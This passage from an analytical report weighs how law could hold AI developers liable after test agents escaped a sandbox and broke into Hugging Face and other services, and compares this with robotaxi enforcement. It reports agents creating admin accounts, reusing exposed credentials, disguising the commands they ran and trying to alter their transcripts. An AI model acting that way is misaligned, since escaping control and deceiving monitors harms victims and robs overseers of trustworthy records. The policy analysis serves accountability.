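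Under current law, someone suing OpenAI would have to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Weil noted that the practical obstacles to a suit were missing, since OpenAI had identified itself, had published its decision to weaken the safeguards and could afford to pay. But a court would first have to decide what counts as reasonable care when developers cannot verify that a model will behave as intended. The company also holds most of the evidence. Weil thought the weakened safeguards were Hugging Face's best argument, but he wasn't sure that weakening them had been unreasonable, given what OpenAI knew and the test's purpose.

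Hugging Face could now use OpenAI's own report, published a month later, to argue that OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after learning that agents had taken over part of its research system. OpenAI would reply that it had dealt with the flaws it knew about, and that the agents then escaped through one that nobody had reported. A jury would have to decide whether a careful company would have waited longer. Weil would avoid that question through strict liability, which would make developers pay however careful they had been.

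### What has followed

Hugging Face has not tested any of these theories. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that there should be a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks, but that his company would not take legal action "at this time", which leaves open a later suit. By then the two companies were investigating the intrusion together, and OpenAI had given Hugging Face's security team special access to its models.

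*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) covers a Senate subcommittee hearing held on 30 September. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that AI developers should pay for faulty products as other manufacturers do. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked the government and companies to publish more about incidents. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

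Also on 30 September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). The article wrongly dates the Hugging Face breach to June, so its report of the inquiry needs confirmation from a stronger source. Mills also reported that no criminal charges had followed, and that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had announced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to companies that develop or operate AI agents.

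OpenAI changed its conduct before any court or regulator required it to. It shut down the workloads using the research model's family by 23 July, and two days later stopped all training and use of the model. Schneier thought the break-in would have become an international crisis if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents had also accessed the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access. Hugging Face's own staff had detected the break-in there, so the company publicly disclosed it three days after it ended.

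Two delays made up those twelve weeks. For at least six of them OpenAI did not know what its agents had done, so no duty to report could have produced a warning. Once it knew, it took between ten days and about six weeks to report the access. A legal deadline could shorten that second delay, and it would work well on a company like OpenAI because a regulator could fine the company for reporting late without proving that anyone there intended the access.

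Notification of this kind depends on an owner who keeps records of what its agents do, reviews them and is willing to tell the victim. OpenAI was already reviewing its models' past activity when it learned of the Medicare access. On 28 July it had announced that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more during other tests. A smaller operator might never have reviewed its records, and a dishonest one might have concealed the results. The portal's administrators would then have had to find the access in their own records.

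### What limited the harm

Weil argued that the agents' narrow aim was the only barrier left once OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and the sandbox had failed. They were focused on a test, so they left other customers' data alone. The next group of agents may not have such limited goals. Hugging Face's defenders acted, but it is hard to say how much of the attack they cut short. Many agents stopped early on 12 July because their test runs ended, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine.

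Some of the measures the two companies took would have worked whatever the agents were after. The first was detection, which worked only when somebody acted on it. OpenAI's tools had raised an alert two weeks before the break-in, but the staff on call let the test continue. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which matters because the agents spread through its systems over a weekend.

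Detection also requires records that the agents cannot alter. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts that the METR and Redwood investigators examined, agents made it look as though they were running one command while they ran another. These were small and obvious experiments, and Greenblatt wrote that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Some agents also tried to change their past transcripts, but the investigators did not see any succeed. A company that relies on such transcripts to learn what its agents did would do well to store them where the agents cannot access them.

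A safeguard against human misuse hindered Hugging Face's analysis. The company first sent the attackers' commands to commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days. It now advises other defenders to have a suitable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

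Shutting off access worked on the agents just as it would have on a human thief, because a stolen token stops working once its issuer cancels it, whoever holds it. But the defenders had to be thorough. OpenAI withdrew the agents' shared login to its package service on 5 and 6 July, and within days agents were back on the message board and had found another way out. After 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, temporarily blocked all outgoing connections from the test environment, and eventually removed the package service from it. OpenAI could also switch off the model, because it owned it. Anthropic had no such control over the people in GTG-1002, who could come back under new names after every ban.

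OpenAI reported the flaws in the package software to JFrog, the company that makes it, and helped test the repairs. Once installed, the repairs also protect JFrog's other customers, who had no part in the incident, from criminals who might use the same flaws.

Disclosure was the only one of these measures that relied on a company accepting responsibility. When OpenAI matched its records with Hugging Face's, Hugging Face learned who had been inside its systems and why, and could check its own account against OpenAI's records of what the agents did. OpenAI also promised to notify the owners of the other services its agents had entered. If an abandoned agent enters a service, the owner will get no such notice, because nobody is reviewing the agent's records.

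## Making companies pay without proof of intent: California's AB 316 and the AI Agent Accountability Act

Nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in at Hugging Face, so a criminal case under existing hacking law would probably fail. Under civil law, however, people can owe money for harm they never meant to cause, and California no longer lets companies blame the AI when someone sues them. Two US senators want to extend criminal law to careless operators and developers. Gabriel Weil would go further and hold the developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable for some harms.

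These approaches give different results when a company has been careful. Suppose a company builds an agent and tests its hacking skills in an isolated environment. It hires outside experts to check the environment, and its staff watch the agent throughout. The agent still escapes through a flaw nobody knew about and breaks into the booking system of a hospital that has never dealt with the company. The hospital cancels operations and loses $10 million. Whether it gets any of that back depends on the standard of fault.

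| Standard | What the hospital has to prove | What the careful company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | Someone at the company knew of a serious, unjustified risk of a break-in and went ahead anyway | Nothing |
| Negligence | A reasonably careful company would have done more, and this would have prevented the loss | Probably nothing |
| Strict liability | The agent broke in and caused the loss | 10 million dollars |

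### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 316 in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. In a civil lawsuit, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff." The defendant may still present "evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability" and evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

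The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses knew of no defendant who had ever won with the argument the bill forbids (*AB 316*, 2025). Its one example of an attempt came from Canada. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 dollars.

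A company has a stronger version of the argument when its agent breaks into a stranger's computers. In negligence law, a careless defendant can sometimes avoid paying by showing that another party's independent act came between the carelessness and the harm. For example, a landlord who leaves a building unlocked may owe nothing if an arsonist burns it down. A company could admit that its test environment was weak but argue that the agent chose to escape. AB 316 appears to rule out that defence before any court has had to consider it.

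TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They feared that courts might read it as excluding all evidence about an AI system, including evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that another party shared the blame. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify that defendants could still present such evidence. Courts may still find it hard to separate this evidence from the barred argument that the AI acted on its own. In the hospital's lawsuit, the software company could present records showing that the agent had never tried to leave the environment in a thousand earlier tests, because they bear on whether anyone could have foreseen the escape. But the same records would also suggest to a jury that the agent acted on its own.

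The hospital would probably lose that lawsuit. AB 316 does not change the ordinary rules of negligence, so the hospital would have to identify something that a careful company would have done and this one did not. But the company had hired experts and watched the agent. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". California's analysts still thought it might encourage more people to sue, with each eight-hour court day costing about $10,500 in staff time. They also noted that state and local agencies that use AI could face more claims.

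### The AI Agent Accountability Act

AB 316 has no effect on criminal cases. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to AI agents. The government technology news site MeriTalk reports that operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss", and that developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to build reasonable safeguards against hacking when they knew, or had reason to know, what the agent could do.

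An operator nearly always knows that it is running an agent, so the dispute in most cases would be about recklessness. In MeriTalk's description, the agent is the one acting recklessly, and courts have no settled way to judge an agent's state of mind. Hawley had described the plan differently in a newspaper article two days earlier, where, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports, he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way." Under that version, a prosecutor would look at the operator's decisions, such as giving an agent hacking tools and an open internet connection despite warnings. The final wording will matter because a court could find an operator guilty under one version and not the other.

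The standard for developers is lower. Someone who had "reason to know" about a danger may never have thought about it, so the developer's offence is close to negligence. Critics could fairly object that this nearly abandons mens rea, but requiring actual knowledge would reward ignorance. A company that tested its agent's hacking skills would create evidence of its own knowledge, while a competitor that ran no tests could claim ignorance. The "reason to know" standard makes it harder for the competitor to escape liability.

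The software company would probably avoid conviction under either part of the bill. It knew its agent could hack, because it was testing for that, so the outcome of a trial would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. A company that had skipped the checks and ignored alerts would be at real risk of conviction, even though none of its staff intended a break-in. Existing law does not cover this second company, and covering it is the main change the bill would make.

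Published accounts of the bill give no figures for fines or prison terms. Hawley wrote that his proposal would increase criminal penalties, and Murphy said that the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time". Prison has an advantage over damages because a court can imprison an executive even if the company has no money, and insurance cannot cover a prison sentence. The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general ask a court to stop a developer or operator that commits, attempts or conspires to commit a hacking offence. If the company obeys, such an order works as well against a bankrupt company as a rich one.

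The bill is still a proposal. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm article dated 9 November, discusses what would happen if it passes and notes that no federal statute deals with liability for AI agents. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In the House of Representatives, however, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties such as the hospital to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

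The administration has focused on people who deliberately misuse agents. In June 2026 a presidential order directed the Justice Department to prioritize cases against bad actors who use AI agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026). That order would help against a group like GTG-1002 but not in the hospital's case, because the attacker there had no bad actor behind it.

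### Strict liability and the keepers of wild animals

American law already makes some people pay for accidents that they took reasonable care to prevent. Someone who keeps a tiger must compensate a neighbour whom it mauls, even if the cage was strong. The same rule covers blasting with explosives and crop dusting. Weil argues that it should also cover frontier AI development, because a substantial risk remains even when developers take reasonable care. The rule applies only to the danger that makes the activity unusual, so a visitor who trips over a sleeping tiger would have to prove that the owner was negligent. A break-in by a hacking agent is plainly the kind of danger that would count.

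Weil cites the Hugging Face case as evidence. OpenAI had written rules forbidding such conduct, trained its models to follow them and isolated the test environment. He does not think these precautions were obviously careless, yet they all failed. The warnings OpenAI received before July weaken this example somewhat, but his argument does not depend on it and applies well to the software company. Under strict liability that company would owe the hospital the full 10 million dollars, and nobody would have to decide what counts as careful testing.

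The comparison with tigers has limits because American courts have usually reserved strict liability for uncommon activities, and millions of people may soon run agents to book travel or sort email. Weil avoids most of this difficulty by applying strict liability to the development of frontier models, which only a few companies do. A court would still have to decide where the frontier lies, and a company just below it would be liable only for negligence.

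Weil also points to bills in Rhode Island and New York that would divide responsibility between users and developers. If an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong for a human, and neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended it or was negligent, the developer would pay even if it had been careful. A careful business that bought an agent would therefore owe nothing if the agent misbehaved. Paul Ohm, who had compared the July reports to a confession, also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He thought state civil law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could support some cases in the meantime.

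### What each rule does to spending on safety

Deciding who pays after an accident also affects what companies do beforehand. When the software company was deciding whether to hire the outside experts, they charged 50,000 dollars, and their checks would cut the chance of a break-in costing 10 million dollars from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This would reduce the expected harm from 200,000 dollars to 50,000. The saving of 150,000 dollars is three times the experts' fee, so society is better off if the company hires them.

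Whether the company gains from hiring them depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for.

| The company's position | Expected payment without experts | Expected payment with experts | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always pays in full | 200,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Victims can prove fault one time in five | 40,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| It has only 2 million dollars to lose | 40,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
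| Fault is hard to prove and it has only 2 million | 8,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

A company that always pays will hire the experts, because spending 50,000 dollars on them saves it 150,000. In every other row they would save 30,000 dollars or less, so a company that cared only about money would not hire them. They become worth hiring once victims can prove fault more than one time in three, or once the company has more than about 3.3 million dollars to lose.

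In principle, negligence law can also provide enough incentive. If courts could always tell whether a company had taken care, a company that skipped the experts would expect to pay 200,000 dollars, and one that hired them would expect to pay nothing. Hiring them would therefore reduce a company's expected payment by even more than under strict liability. But if courts find the careless company at fault only one time in five, its expected payment drops to 40,000 dollars, which is less than the experts' fee. Negligence law is thus weak for AI agents mainly because fault is hard to prove, as Weil expected it to be in a suit by Hugging Face.

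AB 316 helps a little with this, because it removes one way a careless company could defeat a good claim. If it raised the chance of success from one in five to one in four, the saving would grow from 30,000 dollars to 37,500, still too small to pay for the experts. The criminal bill adds the threat of prison, which may matter more to executives than any sum in the table. But prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, so the chance of conviction could be lower than a hospital's chance of winning damages.

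These calculations assume that the company knows the chance of escape, but no one can say whether it is 2 per cent or 0.2 per cent for a model that nobody has run. A company that underestimates the danger will buy too little protection under any of these rules. Strict liability at least gives it a reason to investigate, since it cannot later excuse itself by saying the danger was unforeseeable.

### Owners who cannot pay, and whether insurance helps

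The company with 2 million dollars is what lawyers call judgment-proof. It could not pay what a court would order, so the threat of having to pay deters it much less. Strict liability doesn't help, because a court could order the company to pay 10 million dollars, or fine it 100 million, and it would still lose only its 2 million. Small start-ups are in this position from the beginning, and a large firm can put itself there by moving risky work into a subsidiary with few assets. Even the richest developers can be judgment-proof if the disaster is big enough. Weil's example is an escape like the one in July in which the agents attack critical infrastructure and do more damage than the developer could pay for.

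Contracts can make this worse. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers has changed its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A hospital that never signed those terms can still sue the provider. But a customer that did sign may have to absorb losses that the provider was better able to prevent, and the customer often has less money than the provider.

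Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, so that victims could collect more than the developer is worth. Suppose the company with 2 million dollars must buy 10 million dollars of cover. If the insurer can check whether the experts have inspected the test environment, it might charge roughly 200,000 dollars without an inspection and 50,000 with one, plus its own costs. The company would then save 150,000 dollars in premiums by hiring the experts, just as a rich company would save by hiring them under strict liability.

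An insurer that couldn't tell whether a company had hired the experts would charge the same either way. The company would then have no financial reason to hire them, and it could become more careless than before, since it would no longer be risking even its own 2 million. Compulsory insurance therefore helps only as much as insurers can inspect the companies they cover. Insurers also have few past AI incidents to base prices on, whereas car insurers have millions of claims. And somebody has to block uninsured agents from running, or the least responsible operators won't buy a policy.

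Weil acknowledges that some risks are too large or too closely linked to insure. A fire insurer relies on houses burning down at different times, but a fault in one widely used model could make thousands of agents misbehave on the same day. For uninsurable risks, he proposes punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's actual loss) when a smaller accident reveals the danger.

Suppose a test carries a 2 per cent chance of a 10 million dollar accident and a 0.01 per cent chance of a 10 billion dollar disaster, and that the company and its insurer could pay at most 1 billion. The expected cost of the disaster is 1 million dollars, but the company and its insurer expect to pay only 100,000 of it. To cover the missing 900,000, a court would add 45 million dollars to the damages whenever the smaller accident happened, because 2 per cent of 45 million is 900,000. The company would then face the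 full cost of the risk while it could still pay.

The 0.01 per cent estimate would be hard to settle in court. If one expert put the chance of disaster ten times higher, the award would rise to 450 million dollars, and courts have no record of such disasters to help them choose between estimates. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so judges would have to break with that practice to impose them on a careful company.

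Weil would require insurance from the moment a developer starts using a model internally, and perhaps earlier. Most AI rules, existing or proposed, apply only when a company releases a product, and the July break-in happened during internal testing. If insurance were required only at release, the software company could have tested its agent uninsured and bought a policy after the hospital had lost its money.

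### Innovation and open-weight models

Opponents of these laws say they would slow American AI companies. At the hearing on 30 September, two Republican senators, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, stressed the need to keep up with China. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) made a similar case against an earlier Hawley bill, the AI LEAD Act, which would have made developers liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The article argued that protecting their tools would take developers time and resources that "could otherwise go to maintaining American AI dominance."

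That objection is weak against a standard of reasonable care. Such a standard requires a company to spend 50,000 dollars to prevent 150,000 dollars of expected harm, and skipping that spending does not make a country richer. Companies could still overspend if they feared harsh juries, which is a reason to define reasonable care clearly.

The objection has more force against strict liability, because even a careful company would have to pay for the risk that remains after its precautions. Suppose the software company expects a profit of 40,000 dollars from its project after paying the experts, other people would gain 300,000 dollars, and the expected harm from the remaining risk of a break-in is 50,000 dollars. The company would go ahead under negligence law, but under strict liability it would expect to lose 10,000 dollars and cancel the project, even though the total gains exceed the expected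 harm by 290,000 dollars. Charging more would solve this only if the people who benefit are paying customers, so it wouldn't help a company that publishes its safety research or gives its software away.

Open-weight models are the clearest case. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run the model. The developer may earn nothing from most users, cannot see what they do with the model and cannot switch off a copy that goes wrong. Under the principle in the Rhode Island and New York bills, it could still owe damages for an accident involving a careful user it had never heard of. Insurers would have trouble pricing that risk, and fewer American companies would probably release open models. That would also hurt defenders such as Hugging Face, which needed a downloadable model to analyse the July attack.

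Exempting open models would leave the hospital with nobody to claim from if a downloaded model harmed it while a careful user was running it. The developer also cannot switch off a downloaded copy, which makes the release more dangerous and is part of the case for strict liability. A negligence rule is a reasonable compromise for these models, because a developer could defend itself by showing that it had tested the model properly before releasing it. AB 316 fits that approach because it applies to people who modify a model as well as to those who build it, and it lets the original developer show that a later modification caused the harm.

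### The objection that there is always a human

Many lawyers would say that AI agents do not create a new problem of responsibility. Some person or company always built the system, ran it or profited from it, so the only difficulty is proving which of them should pay. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin gave an academic version of this view in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They argue that because AI programs lack intentions, courts should hold the people who design and use them to objective standards of conduct, based on what a reasonable person would have done.

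Practising lawyers made a similar argument after the July incidents. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) welcomes a Stanford white paper which argues that autonomy alone should not create a gap in responsibility. Dickinson Wright cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. On that view, a company cannot claim that its agent acted on its own. The firm lists the people who may be responsible for an agent: its developer, the vendor who packaged it, the business that gave it passwords, and the employee who started it, sometimes without telling the company's lawyers or IT staff.

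People are already suing on this basis. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws, arguing that the company cannot escape the consequences by claiming "an AI did it." OpenAI is contesting the suit and points out that it published a technical report, slowed its development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and, personally, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails that an outside party has approved.

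The objection is correct for a company like OpenAI, which can weigh a threat even though it intended no harm. Making proof easier would solve most of the problem with such a company, as the table of savings shows, and under strict liability the victim would not have to prove fault.

That solution works only if the victim knows whose agent it was and the owner has enough to lose. Dickinson Wright describes an attack in May 2026 on RubyGems, a registry from which programmers download software. The attack involved hundreds of packages, and the registry had to pause new sign-ups. Independent researchers later connected it to OpenAI's agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names, and OpenAI has said it is investigating. Without clues like these, the registry would not know whom to sue, and easier rules of proof would not help. The hospital would have the same problem if the software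 company had kept no records and the agent had left no trace of its origin. The company would then expect to pay nothing under any of these laws and would have no financial reason to hire the experts.

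## Traffic enforcement when there is no driver

A driverless taxi's number plate makes it easy to trace to its owner, but until July 2026 police in California couldn't ticket one for a moving violation. In late September 2025, officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo robotaxi make an illegal U-turn. They pulled it over and found the driver's seat empty. The department explained that its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'" (Carrier Management, 2025), so the officers reported the error to Waymo instead of writing a ticket.

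A spokesman for the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains in the Los Angeles Times article *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that state law required officers to issue these tickets to a licensed person, and that the offence then counted against that person's licence. This rule is usually sensible because it punishes the driver rather than the car's owner. In San Bruno nobody had intended the U-turn, but the police knew which company to contact and Waymo could change how its cars drive, so California lacked only a procedure for dealing with the company.

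Parking tickets go to a vehicle's owner, so they can be issued even when there is no driver. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026), a blog post relaying a local news site's count, reports that San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 of them between January 2025 and 17 July 2026. The fines totalled 957,008 dollars, or about 115 dollars each. Waymo received almost as many tickets in the first six and a half months of 2026 as in all of 2025. Its fleet also grew, so the figures don't prove that its parking got worse, but there is little sign in them that the fines changed its behaviour.

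### A notice to the manufacturer

California's solution was Assembly Bill 1777, which became law on 27 September 2024, according to CalMatters. Under the text in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), an officer who sees a self-driving car break a traffic law may issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The law defines the manufacturer as the company that installed the self-driving technology, even if another company built the car, so Waymo receives the notices for its Jaguars. The police don't have to work out whether the sensors, the software or a member of staff caused the violation.

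Officers have been able to issue these notices since 1 July 2026. The officer records the alleged offence, the time, the place and the plate number, confirms that the car was driving itself, and leaves the form with the car's registration and insurance papers. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the company 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit. The DMV can also demand video, sensor data and the car's steering and braking commands, a more complete record than police usually get from a human driver.

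The notice carries no fine. It does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may contest it. Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, reported critics' complaint that the bill did not specify what would happen to a company that received one. The DMV has since said, in a statement reprinted by The Washington Times (2026), that it would investigate and decide what the company had to fix. If the company couldn't fix it, the DMV might restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. A single illegal U-turn will therefore probably mean only some paperwork for Waymo, but a company whose cars keep making the same mistake could lose its permit.

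### Restricting the permit

That threat is credible because no company may run driverless cars on California's public roads without the DMV's approval. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026) describes the requirements. For ordinary cars, the company must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, then submit a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe. It must also have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee.

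Under rules adopted in April 2026, the California DMV can also impose limits short of a ban. It can reduce the fleet, confine the cars to certain areas, roads, hours or weather, or require a person on board. It normally gives 30 days' notice before suspending a permit, but it can act immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard or the company has misrepresented safety information. If a company requests a hearing on an immediate order, the DMV must hold one within 21 days, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV doesn't have to prove intent or negligence. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

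A restriction punishes the company, which loses business, and also works as denial, because the cars stop doing the dangerous thing. The California DMV barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026, after the company had carried passengers on them for a year. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo's cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones several times in April and May. Waymo paused freeway rides and in June recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis. Service resumed later in the year. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymos drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic.

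The DMV barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state until the company shows that its corrections work. Waymo said nobody was hurt near Burlingame and no vehicles collided, so there was probably no victim who could sue. The DMV still acted within six days. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states, where the order has no force.

The June recall shows that being able to update every car is useful only if the update works. Waymo had corrected its software across the fleet, but the same kind of error happened again, and three cars made that error in the same place.

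Taking driverless cars off the road can also make people less safe if human drivers replace them and crash more often. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. The DMV's narrower powers help limit this risk. It stopped Waymo's freeway driving, while the company's service on ordinary streets, which Waymo put at over half a million trips a week, continued.

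### The person nearest the car

California's law specifies who receives the notice, and the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also specifies who is not to blame. A "user-in-charge", meaning a person in a position to control the car while it drives itself, commits no offence through the way the car drives. This immunity has exceptions and can end, for example, if the car prompts the person to take over and they don't do so in time.

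Responsibility for the driving passes to a company that the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity. A public register must identify this company for each authorised vehicle, according to the law firm SHMA. A car that can travel with no user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator to oversee it. Possible sanctions include compliance notices, fines and the loss of a licence or authorisation, according to Ashfords, another law firm. A company can also face criminal liability, for example if it provides false safety information that leads to a death or serious injury. The law firm CMS reports that the government expects the whole system to be in operation in the second half of 2027, so the immunity has not yet been applied to a real crash.

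The immunity would apply only in authorised vehicles, not in prototypes whose safety drivers are there to catch the system's mistakes. On 18 March 2018 a prototype that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car maker's emergency braking during automated driving and reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

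The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The investigators gave her distraction as the probable cause. Among the contributing factors they listed Uber's poor oversight of its safety drivers, which they attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests on public roads eight days after the crash, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case wrote that there was no basis for criminal liability for Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

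Vasquez's case fits what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that blame for the failure of a complex automated system tends to fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. Whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside, the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the company that made it. Elish's main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447, in which the operators had to make sense of a confusing system during an emergency and received much of the blame.

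Vasquez deserved some of the blame, because watching the road was her job. But the charge against her gave Uber no reason to put a second person back in the car or improve how its system handled pedestrians. It may have made other safety drivers more attentive, though people are poor at watching a machine that almost never fails, even when they fear prison.

With no safety driver on board, the nearest human may be an employee watching several cars on a screen. In CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, California state senator Dave Cortese asks "where is the nearest human?" and answers that it is the remote operator. He has introduced a bill that would limit how many vehicles each operator can monitor, giving operators a realistic chance of intervening. Without a limit, a prosecutor could charge an operator for a crash the operator had no time to prevent.

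### What Cruise left out

A regulator that withdraws permits depends on information largely supplied by the companies it regulates. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

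The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said the video Cruise first showed its officials ended before the dragging, but Cruise said it had shown them the full video. Three other agencies later penalised Cruise for how it reported the crash.

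| Agency | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | 112,500 dollars |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | September 2024 | 1.5 million dollars |
| US Justice Department | November 2024 | 500,000 dollars, under an agreement to defer prosecution |

In its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. That offence requires intent, which prosecutors found in the report because people wrote it and left out that the taxi had dragged a pedestrian. They could not have found intent in the taxi's automated move to pull over. A duty to report therefore makes someone choose between honesty and concealment after an unintended accident, and the threat of punishment can influence that choice.

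The suspension probably hurt Cruise more than the fines, which came to about 2.1 million dollars. Two days after the DMV acted, the company halted its driverless cars nationwide. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the suspension was at most one cause.

### What the cars have that AI agents lack

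California could fix traffic enforcement without finding a driver because the cars already met several conditions. The simplest is that each car has a number plate, which an officer can read from the street without the company's help and which identifies one manufacturer that must answer for the car. In the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, the agents' logins led to customers who had nothing to do with the attack. Proposals to register AI agents or give them identifiers are meant to provide something like a number plate.

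The permit system is harder to copy for AI agents. A robotaxi company needs a permit before it can carry passengers, and the state can revoke it, but nobody needs a licence to run an AI agent for ordinary tasks. A legislature could require one from the few companies that train the most advanced models, but extending that to every operator would mean licensing anyone with a computer. Unlicensed agents would also be harder to detect than unlicensed robotaxis, which need expensive sensors and drive past police officers. An agent needs only a rented server, and its network traffic can look like anyone else's.

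The third condition is central control of the software. Waymo runs its own cars, so it can update or stop all of them. A developer that hosts its own model has similar control, which OpenAI used in July, but the developer of a downloadable model does not. Operators of a hosted model still give their agents different tools and instructions, so a correction that works for one agent may not work for another. Central control of cars will also weaken if companies sell self-driving cars to private owners. California's rules already require a manufacturer to notify the owners of affected cars when the DMV restricts its permit.

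Some of AB 1777's rules could also work for companies that host AI agents. The law requires a robotaxi company to staff an emergency telephone line whenever its cars are on the road, answer calls within 30 seconds, and have someone available who can immobilise the car. A similar line at an AI company would let the victim of a runaway agent get it stopped while it was still doing damage. But the victim has to know which company to call, and in July Hugging Face did not.

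## Customer checks at cloud computing providers

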